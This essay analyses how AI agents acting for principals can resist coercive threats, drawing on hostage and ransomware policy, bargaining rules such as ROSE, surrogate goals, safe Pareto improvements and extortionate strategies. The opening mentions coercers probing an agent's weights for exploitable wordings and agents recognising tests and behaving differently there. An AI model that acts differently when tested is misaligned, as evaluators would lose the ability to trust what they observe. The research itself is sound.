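A coercer with the agent's weights can still run and test it. If the agent refuses all of 300 realistic ultimatums, the coercer can be about 95% confident that it yields to fewer than 1% of ultimatums of that kind. This result may not hold for the real ultimatum, which may threaten a larger loss than any of the tests did. The agent may also recognise the tests and behave differently in them. Even an agent that refuses every threat may comply with a demand that it classifies as a warning or a legitimate claim. Testing would help a coercer find wordings that the agent classifies this way, and it would reveal any limit on the losses the agent will accept.

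A coercer that perfectly understood the agent's weights would still need to know two things. The first is whether the agent it examined is the one commanding the boats, which a cryptographic fingerprint and trusted hardware might establish. The second is whether anyone can overrule, retrain or switch off the agent, which can't be learned from the weights. The principal could prove its commitment only by showing that it had given up control, but few governments would want to give up control of an armed fleet or let an adversary study how it fights. A neutral inspector could examine the agent and report only its policy, but the coercer would have to trust the inspector.

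Inspection is therefore more useful against moderate threats than against catastrophic ones. It could plausibly raise a coercer's accuracy above 75%, but for a punishment of 990, the coercer has to be right 99% of the time, and a small doubt about a hidden override is enough to prevent that.

### Coercers that make threats regardless

Some coercers will threaten an agent no matter how visible its policy is. Suppose a fraction of coercers threaten everyone and the rest read policies with 90% accuracy. In the patrol example, refusing is then better than yielding only if less than about 23% of coercers are indiscriminate. If the punishment is a loss of 90 instead of 30, even a single indiscriminate coercer makes yielding better.

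Some coercers make such threats because they misjudge the agent. Every target has a reason to say that it never gives in, so coercers learn to discount the claim, and some will discount it when it is true. Others committed themselves before the agent took command, so its policy came too late to influence them.

A coercer with an audience may also punish a refuser to frighten other targets. A well-known refuser might attract this kind of coercer, because punishing it would make more of an impression than punishing an obscure one.

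Other coercers gain from the attack itself, so a policy of refusal reduces its value to them but does not eliminate it. According to the Home Office's *Ransomware consultation options assessment* (2025), criminals who steal an organisation's data can sell it or use it for fraud as well as demand a ransom. Terrorists who take hostages may want publicity as much as money, and they have continued to kidnap British and American citizens for propaganda even though both governments refuse to pay.

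### No-concession rules for kidnappings

The American rule against concessions to terrorists began with a refusal made after hostages had been taken. In 1973 gunmen in Sudan held two American diplomats and a Belgian official and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014) recounts that President Nixon, asked about the demand at a press conference, said the government would not give in to blackmail. The gunmen heard this on the news and killed all three men hours later. Nixon's answer became general policy. It came too late to deter that kidnapping, so any benefit had to come from deterring later ones. RAND adds that a study in the 1970s found little correlation between governments' negotiating policies and whether kidnappings occurred.

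More recent figures suggest that refusing concessions is dangerous for hostages. *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die*, from the Washington think tank New America, compared Western hostages of jihadist groups, using press reports, government documents, academic studies and data from the charity Hostage US. Eight in ten hostages from European Union countries went free, compared with one in four Americans and one in three Britons. The American Security Project's *Hostage Diplomacy* quotes a similar finding for the years 2001 to 2016. Among Westerners taken hostage by terrorists, militants or pirates, Americans died or stayed in captivity at more than double the average rate.

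These figures allow a rough version of the break-even calculation. About 20% of the EU hostages did not go free, compared with 75% of the Americans. If the difference is entirely due to policy, refusing to pay leaves fewer Americans dead or captive only if it prevents at least 73% of the kidnappings that would otherwise happen. The figure for Britons is 70%. The true thresholds may be lower, because the groups that seize Americans may be more interested in killing them regardless of US policy.

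Analysts disagree about whether the rule prevents anything like that many kidnappings. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear evidence that terrorists target Americans less often because of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *US Government Will Not Pay Ransom* argues that kidnappers are less interested in Americans than in Europeans, but describes the evidence as largely anecdotal.

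By one count, terrorists kidnapped 84 Americans between 2001 and the mid-2010s, more people than from any other country. That looks bad for the policy of refusing ransom, but supporters argue that the number would have been much higher if the United States had paid. The total alone cannot show whether they are right, because it also depends on how many Americans live and travel in dangerous places and on how much publicity an American captive attracts. Testing their claim would require knowing how many Americans terrorists would have taken if the United States had paid, which nobody can observe directly.

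The two sides also disagree about how much armed groups depend on ransoms. Refusing to pay is partly meant to deprive these groups of funds, a benefit that the break-even calculation leaves out. New America estimates that ransoms provided at most 4% of ISIS's income in 2014, but the Council on Foreign Relations describes ransom as an important source of funding for radical groups in the Sahel and northern Nigeria. Most victims in Nigeria are locals whose families routinely pay, so a foreign government's refusal affects only a small part of the kidnappers' business.

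Governments have also tried banning families from paying ransoms. *Lessons from History*, by the security company Recorded Future, argues that such bans may reduce payments over time but lead some families to hire private negotiators and stop reporting kidnappings. This underreporting would make a ban look more successful than it was, because recorded kidnappings and payments would both fall.

### Bans on ransomware payments

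Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment. Most of these criminals want money, so they should respond to a policy of refusal more readily than terrorists do.

North Carolina and Florida have tested a policy of refusal by banning public bodies from paying ransoms. StateScoop reported that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, including schools, courts and the state university, while Florida's excludes educational institutions. A North Carolina official said in The Record's *An inside look into states efforts to ban govt ransomware payments* that the law took the decision away from victims and gave criminals less reason to seek payment.

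In *Roadmap to Potential Prohibition of Ransomware Payments*, Daniel, Davis and colleagues (2024) reported that early results showed no clear decrease in attacks on public bodies that were barred from paying. They gave no attack counts and made no comparison with similar states, so the bans might have prevented some attacks even as ransomware was spreading everywhere. Daniel, Davis and their colleagues co-chair the Ransomware Task Force, a group of security specialists, and they opposed a general ban under the conditions of the time. StateScoop reported that the Task Force itself had been unable to agree on whether to prohibit payments.

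Brett Callow, an analyst at the security company Emsisoft, offered another explanation in an interview with Cybersecurity Dive. Criminals in Russia may not know that a state has a ban, or even which state their victim is in. He expected them to notice a national ban, though. If he is right, the state bans are little evidence of how coercers would respond to a policy they knew about.

British specialists raised the same doubt about their own government's plan. *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) summarises a workshop with 38 participants, mostly from industry, on a proposal to ban ransom payments by public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. Participants thought the ban would probably reduce payments but doubted that it would deter attacks, because most attackers break in wherever they find an opening and few would understand how Britain defines critical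 infrastructure. The paper also records the point that British victims are probably a single-digit percentage of the world total, so losing their payments would hardly damage the ransomware business. MacColl later told *The Times*, in comments reproduced in RUSI's *Businesses banned from paying hackers’ ransoms to target cybercrime* (2025), that criminals would probably take notice only if there were a full ban.

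The Home Office was more hopeful, arguing that criminals choose targets partly by whether they expect them to pay, and would lose interest once they learned that the covered sectors did not. It expected attacks to continue until then. It put no monetary value on the benefits because criminals' behaviour was too uncertain. It also thought attacks were unlikely to shift to other businesses, since attackers are opportunistic. But if attackers choose victims too indiscriminately to move elsewhere, the ban may not deter them either.

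On 3 December 2026 the British government said it would go ahead with a ban on ransom payments by hospitals, schools, councils and infrastructure operators such as power stations and transport hubs (Cabinet Office, *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, 2026). The ban still needs legislation, so there is no evidence yet of its effects. The government will tell infrastructure operators that the ban applies to them but, for security reasons, will not publish a full list. Attackers may therefore not know which victims the law forbids to pay, and a spokesperson gave no answer to a question about how the ban would put such attackers off (Martin, *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, 2026). For operators that are not obviously covered, the ban is close to the secret instruction in Katz's model, although a legal penalty gives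 them a reason to refuse after an attack.

Statements of policy are also a poor guide to what victims do, so an attacker has good reason to try a company that says it never pays. The British government estimates that over half of the country's businesses have a policy of not paying, according to Covington's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026). Yet Horton's *Ransomware payment ban* (2025) describes a survey by the security company Semperis, which found that 69% of companies and 83% of public bodies had paid within the past year. Most of the private-sector respondents said they would defy a ban on payments. The Home Office used payment rates of only 11% to 33%, so the surveys must measure different groups or situations.

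Refusal seems to be getting more common. SC Media UK's *Ransomware Resilience* reports that 69% of victims in Verizon's latest annual study of data breaches did not pay and that the median payment had fallen to $139,875. Over the same period, however, ransomware's share of breaches rose from 44% to 48%. This share does not measure the number of attacks, but it provides no evidence that attackers are giving up.

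Coercers may have little reason to respond to a policy of refusal. If 31% of ransomware victims pay and a typical payment equals the median, an attacker collects about $43,000 per victim on average, so any attack that costs less than that is profitable on average. Criminal groups also rent out ready-made malware for a cut of the ransom, which makes attacks cheaper and easier to mount. An attacker that loses almost nothing when a victim refuses can keep threatening everyone until nearly all victims refuse.

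Refusing a ransomware demand generally harms the victim much less than refusing a kidnapper's. The Home Office cites industry research from 2023 in which attacks cost an average of $5.06 million, excluding the ransom, for organisations that paid and $5.17 million for those that refused, so a ransom above about $110,000 would cancel out the saving. If these averages reflect the effect of paying, *P* and *D* are almost equal, and refusal makes sense even if attackers are no better than chance at telling who has a policy of refusal. However, organisations may pay because their situation is already worse, in which case the comparison understates what payment saves them.

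Averages also obscure the attacks that make a ban hardest to maintain. A 2024 attack on Synnovis, a pathology provider, led two London hospital trusts to postpone 10,152 outpatient appointments and 1,710 planned procedures. Daniel and colleagues warned that criminals might test a government's resolve by attacking the services whose disruption it could not tolerate. An exception would save one victim but, if it became known, would draw attackers to similar ones. Participants in the London workshop also expected criminals to cite the exemptions in negotiations, as proof that a hospital could pay if it wanted to.

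## Policies between always refusing and always yielding

An agent that always refuses protects its principal only from the coercers it deters. If a coercer misjudges the agent, or threatens it regardless, the principal loses 30. Several writers have looked for policies that would deter threats as well as always refusing does, but with a smaller loss to the principal when a threat comes anyway. The agent could yield occasionally, or settle disputes by a bargaining rule that gives threats no weight. Its designer could also try to change what coercers threaten to destroy.

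### Yielding just rarely enough

A threat does not have to fail every time to be a bad investment. Suppose the coercer has committed itself to sinking the boats after a refusal, and the agent withdraws with probability *q*. The coercer's expected gain is then

10*q* − 4(1 − *q*) = 14*q* − 4

This is negative whenever *q* is below 2/7, or about 28.6%, which means the agent refuses more than five-sevenths of the time, the same threshold that deters a coercer from binding itself. An agent that yields to 28% of such threats gives coercers no reason to make them. More generally, if the coercer would gain *G* from a concession and lose *C* by carrying out the threat, the agent can yield with any probability below *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). The target's own losses don't affect this limit. If the coercer would lose 90 by sinking the boats, perhaps because other states would impose sanctions, *q* could approach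 0.9.

| Agent's policy | Cost to the coercer of sinking the boats | Coercer's expected gain from a threat | Target's expected loss once threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yield | 4 or 90 | 10 | 10 |
| Always refuse | 4 | −4 | 30 |
| Yield 28% of the time | 4 | −0.08 | 24.4 |
| Always refuse | 90 | −90 | 30 |
| Yield 89% of the time | 90 | −1 | 12.2 |

Yielding some of the time also makes the policy less dependent on coercers reading it correctly. If they recognise a mixed policy as well as they recognise flat refusal, the accuracy they need for the policy to beat always yielding falls from 75% for flat refusal to 71% for the agent that yields 28% of the time, and to 55% for the one that yields 89% of the time.

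Samin's essay on giving in to threats illustrates the idea with a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other. If neither swerves, each loses 100. If only one swerves, he loses 1 and the other gains 5, and if both swerve, nobody gains or loses. They could toss a coin to decide who swerves, which would give each an average of 2, and Samin treats this as the fair outcome. If one driver commits to going straight and the other swerves with probability *p*, the committed driver expects 5*p* − 100(1 − *p*), which is less than 2 when *p* is below about 97.1%. If the other driver swerves 97% of the time, the committed driver gets 1.85 on average and would have done better to accept the coin toss. The driver who usually swerves loses about 4 on average, instead of the 100 he would lose by never giving way.

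Chicken is an unusually favourable case, because the aggressor loses twenty times as much in a collision as he hopes to gain. A coercer that sinks the boats loses less than half of what it would gain from a withdrawal. The agent must therefore refuse about five committed threats in seven, and it saves its principal less than a fifth of the loss from always refusing. One reader of Samin's essay suspected that the approach could be almost as bad as never giving in when applied to complicated real disputes.

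The rule comes from a work of fiction by Yudkowsky, where it is meant to let people with different ideas of fairness make deals. One player proposes a division of $10, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who thinks $5 is fair but is offered $4 accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6. The proposer would keep $6 if the offer were accepted, so on average it gets slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer, but the two still make a deal about 83% of the time. Another reader suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes $5 the proposer's best offer, but the responder would reject 60% of $4 offers.

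In Yudkowsky's version, the chance of acceptance falls a little faster than the demand rises, so larger demands give the coercer a lower expected gain. A coercer might make a demand regardless of the policy, perhaps because it sincerely believes the waters are its own. This version gives it a reason to ask for less, which flat refusal does not. If it asked for a partial withdrawal worth only 2 to it, the agent could yield with a probability of nearly two thirds.

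### What the agent must know and prove

To choose *q*, the agent has to estimate the coercer's payoffs. If it thinks the coercer would lose 90 by sinking the boats and yields 89% of the time, but the coercer would really lose only 4, the coercer gains about 8.5 per threat on average. Coercers therefore have an incentive to exaggerate how much punishing the agent would hurt them, as long as they still seem committed to carrying out the punishment. In Samin's view, an agent with only rough estimates should keep its probability of yielding low enough to be safe.

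An agent that yields almost as often as it can without becoming worth threatening has little room for error. Suppose sinking the boats would also impress a neighbour, which is worth 1 to the coercer. The net cost of sinking them falls to 3, the limit on *q* falls to 3/13 (23%), and an agent that yields 28% of the time becomes worth threatening. Yielding only 20% of the time would leave a margin, but the principal would then lose 26 on average from each threat made anyway. If carrying out a threat costs the coercer nothing, as when a criminal declines to unlock a victim's files, the limit is zero and the agent has to refuse every time.

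The formula also holds only if the coercer is committed to carrying out its threat. A coercer that can back down after a refusal gains 10*q* on average and risks nothing, so any chance of yielding makes bluffing worthwhile. The agent should therefore reserve its occasional concessions for coercers that have visibly committed themselves. It must also make its random choice only once per dispute. If it chose again each time the coercer repeated the ultimatum, five repetitions would give an 81% chance of at least one concession.

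An agent that randomises between refusing and yielding still needs a commitment, because when the draw comes out as "refuse" it has to stand firm even if yielding would harm it less. Randomising also makes the commitment harder to verify. A single concession disproves a policy of never yielding, but it is little evidence of whether an agent yields 28% or 60% of the time. Even over ten threats, an agent that yields 28% of the time has about a 30% chance of yielding at least four times.

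The agent could publish in advance which results of a public lottery would make it withdraw, so that everyone could see it had not chosen the outcome. This would reveal the exact probability that it would withdraw and let coercers check each draw. However, a government might find it hard to explain losing a ship and crew because of a lottery number. One of Samin's readers asked how anyone could announce such a procedure without being accused of gambling with lives.

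### Bargaining rules for two players who can pay each other

A bargaining rule specifies what each side should get, given the actions available to each. An agent could adopt a rule whose outcome doesn't depend on threats, and resist demands for more than the rule gives the other side. Such a rule is difficult to find because what each side can do to the other normally affects how much it can claim.

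The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", shows the problem clearly. It applies to two players who can pay each other and measure their payoffs in the same currency. They first find the actions that produce the largest total payoff and split that total equally. They then work out who would win a hypothetical contest in which each side tries to maximise its own payoff *minus* the other's, and the loser pays the winner half the margin:

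CoCo value for the coercer = ½ × (largest total payoff) + ½ × (value of the contest to the coercer)

Nobody actually fights the contest, but each side gains by being able to do well in it. Diffractor, in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, objects that the rule encourages everyone to invent nastier ways to hurt their opponents. Someone who acquires a costless option that the other side would pay $1,000 to avoid can demand $500 for not using it. (Diffractor is the pseudonym of a writer on game theory.)

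Suppose the coercer can only sink the boats or do nothing, and the target can't move them. The largest total payoff is 0, reached when the coercer does nothing. In the contest, sinking the boats puts the coercer 26 ahead, since it loses 4 and the target loses 30. The coercer's CoCo value is half of that, 13, so the target has to pay the coercer 13 to leave the boats alone. If the target lost 3,000 instead of 30 when the boats sank, the payment would be 1,498.

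Diffractor's alternative is the ROSE value, which stands for "random-order surplus extraction". It imagines that one side moves first and the other then does whatever is best for itself. The first mover can pay the second to choose the response with the highest total payoff instead, and it keeps what is left. The amount it can extract by choosing an action *x* is

*S*(*x*) = (highest total payoff, given *x*) − (highest payoff the other side could get for itself, given *x*)

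The rule then averages the results of letting each side move first:

ROSE value for the coercer = ½ × (largest total payoff) + ½ × (coercer's highest *S* − target's highest *S*)

In the same example, if the coercer does nothing, the total and the target's payoff are both 0, so *S* is 0. If it sinks the boats, the total is −34 and the target's payoff is −30, so *S* is −4. The coercer's highest *S* is therefore 0. The target can only wait, and the coercer's best response is to leave the boats alone, so the target's *S* is also 0. The ROSE value is 0 for both sides, and the target pays nothing.

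ROSE satisfies a formal condition that Diffractor calls threat resistance. It requires that giving each player buttons that destroy the other's payoff not change what anyone receives, even though players can press them alongside any other action without reducing their own payoff. Diffractor also proved that, in games where one side has several actions and the other can only pay, ROSE is the only rule that meets this condition and four other plausible ones. Two of those four are that no side should get less than it can guarantee itself and that no possible gain should go to waste.

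### Harm that depends on the response

In the patrol example, the target can withdraw its boats, and the coercer threatens to sink them only if they stay. The table gives the target's result first.

| | Boats stay | Boats withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| **Coercer does nothing** | 0, 0 | −10, +10 |
| **Coercer sinks the boats only if they stay** | −30, −4 | −10, +10 |

If the coercer moves first and adopts the conditional threat, the highest total is still 0, because the target can withdraw. But the target can now get at most −10 for itself, so the coercer's *S* is 0 − (−10) = 10. If the target moves first, it does best by keeping the boats in place. The coercer then does best by doing nothing, so the target's *S* is 0. The coercer's ROSE value is ½ × (10 − 0) = 5. The target would transfer 5 to the coercer and keep the boats on patrol.

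CoCo would award the coercer 10 in this case, because the threat puts it at least 20 ahead in the contest whatever the target does. ROSE halves that reward, and a more destructive threat would not increase it, because the target could still limit its loss to 10 by withdrawing. But the coercer still gains 5 from a capability that it would otherwise have no reason to use against the boats.

Diffractor's buttons have no effect because they hurt the target equally however it responds. Pressing one reduces the total payoff by as much as it reduces what the target could get for itself, so the coercer has nothing extra to extract. A conditional threat does no harm if the target responds as the coercer wants. It makes the target's other options worse without reducing the highest total, and the coercer can claim the difference. Compellence always has this form, since the coercer promises to withhold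 or stop the harm if the target complies. The formal condition therefore covers harm that no compeller would threaten but not the conditional harm that compellence uses. Diffractor acknowledged this gap. According to a later comment on the proposal, another candidate rule provably closes it but still needs a lot of work.

A rule that ignored *all* conditional harm would ignore some that an agent should consider. One commenter pointed out that a burglar should take account of a householder's ability to defend his gold, even though that ability, like a threat, makes one of the burglar's options worse. As in the deterrent version of the patrol example, payoffs alone don't show which conditional harms a rule should ignore.

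Before developing ROSE, Diffractor proposed another way to weaken threats. Each side would name what it would do if talks failed, but only plans that were best responses to each other would count. The two sides would then split the gains from agreement equally. A plan to sink the boats regardless of what the target did would not qualify, because the coercer would rather do nothing.

The patrol table, however, contains two pairs of plans that are best responses to each other. In one, the coercer does nothing, the boats stay, and the coercer gets 0. In the other, the coercer keeps to its conditional threat and the boats withdraw, so it gets 10 and loses nothing by making the threat. Diffractor acknowledged having no principled way to choose between such fallback points. A reader made the deeper objection that an agent choosing whole policies could sincerely plan to carry out a threat if talks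 failed, even though doing so would leave it worse off. Its opponent could not dismiss such a threat as a bluff.

An agent that adopts a bargaining rule must still be willing to refuse, because a coercer that could get 10 by threatening has no reason to accept less from an agent that would yield. The agent could enforce the rule by yielding only sometimes. If it accepted 5 as the coercer's fair share, it would have to keep the coercer's expected payoff from insisting on everything, 14*q* − 4, below 5, so it could yield to such demands up to 64% of the time. It would lose far fewer boats than an agent that considered 0 fair, but it would have to concede 5 to every neighbour able to make the threat.

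### Surrogate goals

Yielding sometimes still means that the coercer sinks the boats whenever the agent refuses a committed threat. A surrogate goal is meant to prevent that loss. It is an extra goal given to an agent so that coercers threaten something its principal does not mind losing. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. (The Center is a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems.)

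Tobias Baumann named the idea in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, he imagines that Alice, who fears death threats, makes herself care intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob, who wants her money, can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, nobody dies.

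*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives a more practical example. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob's AI agent is instructed to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. She can therefore threaten to burn the money instead and have the same chance of driving him out.

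In the patrol example, the designer could make the agent consider the loss of the boats no worse than the coercer burning 4 of its own money.

| Outcome | Principal's result | Result as the agent values it | Coercer's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent withdraws the boats | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| The agent refuses and the coercer sinks the boats | −30 | −30 | −4 |
| The agent refuses and the coercer burns its money | 0 | −30 | −4 |

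Suppose the agent yields to half of all committed threats. If coercers threaten the boats, the principal loses 20 on average. If they threaten to burn money, it loses only 5, all from the times the agent withdraws. The coercer gains 3 on average either way, because its demand, its chance of success and the cost of carrying out the threat are the same. The designer can give it a reason to switch to the surrogate threat by making that threat slightly cheaper. If burning 3.9 were enough, the coercer would expect to gain 3.05.

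A policy of refusal leaves coercers worse off, so they have a reason to resist it. Baumann warns that they might punish an agent for adopting such a policy, and that they would target what the agent originally cared about. A surrogate goal that leaves coercers no worse off gives them no reason to resist. With a surrogate goal, the principal also doesn't need to decide what settlement would be fair or estimate how likely the coercer is to make a threat.

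However, a surrogate goal doesn't stop coercers from demanding concessions or the agent from making them. It works better alongside a policy that makes threats unprofitable. If the agent yields 28% of the time to either kind of threat, the principal loses an average of 2.8 from a mistaken surrogate threat, compared with 24.4 from a threat to the boats.

### Making the surrogate credible

The coercer has to believe that the agent will respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the real one. If the coercer doesn't believe this, it will threaten the boats instead, and the principal will be no better off.

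The coercer has good reason to doubt the agent, because the principal would like it to ignore threats that do no harm. Suppose the agent yields to half of the threats against the boats but only 20% of the threats to burn money. The coercer would then threaten the boats, because it would expect to gain 3 that way and to lose 1.2 by threatening to burn money. The agent must therefore be as willing to give up something real to save the money as to save the boats. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk calls this property "concession equivalence". The agent can apply it only when responding to threats, without caring about the coercer's money at any other time.

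People usually judge what an agent cares about by watching what it does. Baumann describes the resulting dilemma in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*. A principal does not want its agent to spend effort preventing people from burning money, but if the agent never does, coercers have little evidence that it cares about money being burned. The agent could make some sacrifices for its surrogate goal as proof, or its designer could open its goals to inspection, which would help only as far as coercers can read them. Oesterheld and colleagues have begun to test whether language models can be given the necessary responses.

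Coercers also know more than the agent about their own costs. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem mathematically. Suppose one coercer has a submarine nearby and could sink the boats at a cost of only 2. Against an agent that yields half the time, it would gain 4 on average by threatening the boats and only 3 by threatening to burn money worth 4. The designer could get this coercer to threaten the money instead by making the agent care about the burning of a sum worth 1. But a surrogate that deflects more coercers is also more attractive to threaten. Every coercer could then expect to gain 4.5 from a surrogate threat, and the highest rate at which the agent could yield without making such threats profitable would fall from 2/7 to 1/11.

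A coercer could threaten the boats and the surrogate together. As a remedy, Baumann suggests an open-ended surrogate, such as an aversion that grows with the amount of money burned. A coercer could then make a bigger threat by threatening to burn more money instead of adding the boats.

Yudkowsky, who independently considered a similar idea, objected that the surrogate goal would not be stable. An agent that really cared about the platinum sphere would want to protect it with a second surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody could threaten it. Baumann replies that the agent could commit to keeping the goal. An agent that chooses whole policies might not need to change its goals, because it could see that taking surrogate threats seriously best served its original goals.

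Even a credible surrogate goal would not deflect every attack. A coercer that wants the channel clear gains nothing by burning money, and one that wants to frighten its other neighbours has to destroy something they also value. Surrogate goals work on coercers that want a concession and have no other use for the harm. These are also the coercers that a known policy of refusal is most likely to deter.

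### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) calls such a change "safe" if we can know it is a Pareto improvement without predicting how the parties would otherwise have behaved. One party can make a safe Pareto improvement alone, for example by adopting a surrogate goal, or two parties can make one together.

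Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert and let expert commissions decide whether to claim it. If both send armies to claim it, they fight and each gets −3. If only one does, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If neither does, each gets 1. The governments don't know what their commissions will decide, so they can't tell whether a particular compromise would be better than letting the commissions decide.

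They can instead agree to send only their leaders to claim the desert, and instruct the commissions to treat a clash between unarmed leaders as if it were worth −3. The commissions then face the same choices and apparent payoffs, so they should decide as before. But if both claim the desert, each country actually gets 1 instead of −3, and every other outcome stays the same. Each instruction must apply only if the other country gives the same one, since a country that secretly kept its army could invade its unarmed neighbour. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, studied improvements based on promises that each side can check by watching what the other does, including promises to give up certain options.

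This approach avoids a weakness in the coin toss that Samin recommended for chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, each expects to gain 5, and neither will accept a coin toss worth 2. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how players can agree without settling who would have won. In their version of chicken, each player gets −9 if neither swerves and 3 if both do. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 5.

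One player also has an option that he would never choose for himself but that produces a larger total payoff. The players agree to use it and to pay each other so that every payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. The −9 becomes −2, the 1 becomes 3, the 3 becomes 4 and the 5 stays the same. Each player's incentives have the same structure as before, so each should play the same way and do at least as well. In tests on randomly generated games, allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable than earlier methods did.

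*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) describes another method, which adds renegotiation to the programs that make each side's decisions. The programs bargain as they otherwise would, but if they are heading for conflict, they replace the conflict with an outcome better for both sides. For example, two armies might accept the result of a simulated war. Under certain assumptions about what each side believes, both sides choose to renegotiate, and neither ends up worse off than if it had conceded completely. In the patrol example, the target would lose no more than 10.

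But if renegotiation also spared the coercer its loss of 4, the coercer would have nothing to lose by making the threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk identifies this as one of the main obstacles to such agreements, because parties may make more aggressive demands when conflict is less harmful to them. It suggests that each side should take part only if doing so doesn't change the other's demands.

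Surrogate goals can have the same effect on the target. A principal that expects coercers to burn money instead of sinking boats has reason to order its agent to refuse every threat, since it would lose nothing by refusing. A coercer that anticipates this may threaten the boats instead. The Center therefore thinks a surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. The agent would then already care about the surrogate when deciding how firmly to refuse, and would have as much reason to be cautious as if the boats were at stake.

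## Training agents to resist threats

A designer who has chosen one of these policies still has to get the agent to follow it. For most current agents, developers do this mainly through training. In reinforcement learning, for example, the agent tries actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. Whether this produces an agent that resists threats depends on how coercers behave during training.

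Suppose developers train the agent in the patrol example against a coercer that always threatens the boats and always carries out the threat. The agent loses 30 each time it refuses and 10 each time it withdraws, so it learns to withdraw.

A coercer that also learned would stop making threats once the agent refused more than five-sevenths of them. An agent that refused 72% of threats would therefore lose nothing, but one that starts out refusing 50% may never discover this. It loses 20 on average and would lose 21 if it refused 55%, so training that proceeds by small improvements leads it towards yielding. Training can also weaken an established policy of refusal. An agent that refuses 90% of threats seldom faces any, so its rewards rarely depend on the policy, and whenever a coercer threatens it by mistake, the result favours yielding.

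### How to exploit a learner

Press and Dyson found a subtler way to exploit an agent that learns from its own rewards (*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, 2012). In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting always gives a higher score in a single round, but over many rounds each player can make its cooperation depend on what the other does.

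One player is the coercer and the other is the target. In one of Press and Dyson's strategies, the coercer looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the probability in the last column below. A player's surplus is its payoff minus the 1 that each player gets when both defect.

| Last round | Coercer's surplus | Target's surplus | Coercer's surplus − 3 × target's | Chance that the coercer cooperates next |
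|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | −4 | 11/13 |
| Only the coercer cooperated | −1 | 4 | −13 | 1/2 |
| Only the target cooperated | 4 | −1 | 7 | 7/26 |
| Neither cooperated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each of these chances is 1/26 of the figure in the fourth column, plus 1 if the coercer has just cooperated. Over a long game, the figures in that column must average zero, because otherwise the coercer's rate of cooperation would keep rising or falling. The coercer's average surplus is therefore three times the target's, whatever the target does. This multiple is called the extortion factor. Press and Dyson derived the result from a determinant that equals zero, so researchers call these "zero-determinant" strategies.

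The target can still affect how much both players get.

| How often the target cooperates | Target's average score | Coercer's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 1 |
| Half the time, at random | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Always | 1.91 | 3.73 |

A target that tries to raise its own score will learn to cooperate every time, even though most of the benefit goes to the coercer. Press and Dyson simulated targets that adjusted their strategies in small steps against an extortion factor of 5. All of them ended up cooperating fully, and they scored 1.59 to the coercer's 3.94. Press and Dyson did not prove that this always happens.

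They contrasted such a learner with a target that has a "theory of mind", meaning that it knows the coercer might change its strategy in response. That target may refuse to cooperate in the hope of a better split. But resistance achieves nothing against a committed coercer, one that has fixed its strategy and "gone to lunch", as they put it.

In this game, unlike in the patrol example, a target that gives in still gets more than it would if neither side cooperated. The coercer is offering a poor bargain if the baseline is mutual defection, but making a threat if the baseline is mutual cooperation, which would give the target a payoff of 3.

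Extortioners also do badly against each other, since each waits for the other to cooperate and both get a payoff of 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) found that in an evolving population, extortionate strategies are replaced by less coercive ones unless the players using them can recognise one another.

### People who won't be taught

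People proved to be poor learners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) had 60 German students each play 60 rounds against a computer program, without telling them what kind of opponent they faced. Half played against an extortionate program and half against a generous one, which gave up some of its own payoff to encourage cooperation. Against either program, students could earn the most by cooperating in every round.

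The students cooperated 67.7% of the time with the generous programs but only 34.2% of the time with the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students playing extortionate programs did not cooperate at all, compared with one in 30 of those playing generous programs. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played against, as the theory predicts, but the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones.

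Students lost money by refusing to cooperate. Against the more extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. Some students may not have had time to learn that cooperating earned them more. Hilbe and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar incentives. They think the students cared about fairness, and more than half said that equality had influenced them. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind and also casts doubt on the idea that people adapt only to increase their own payoffs.

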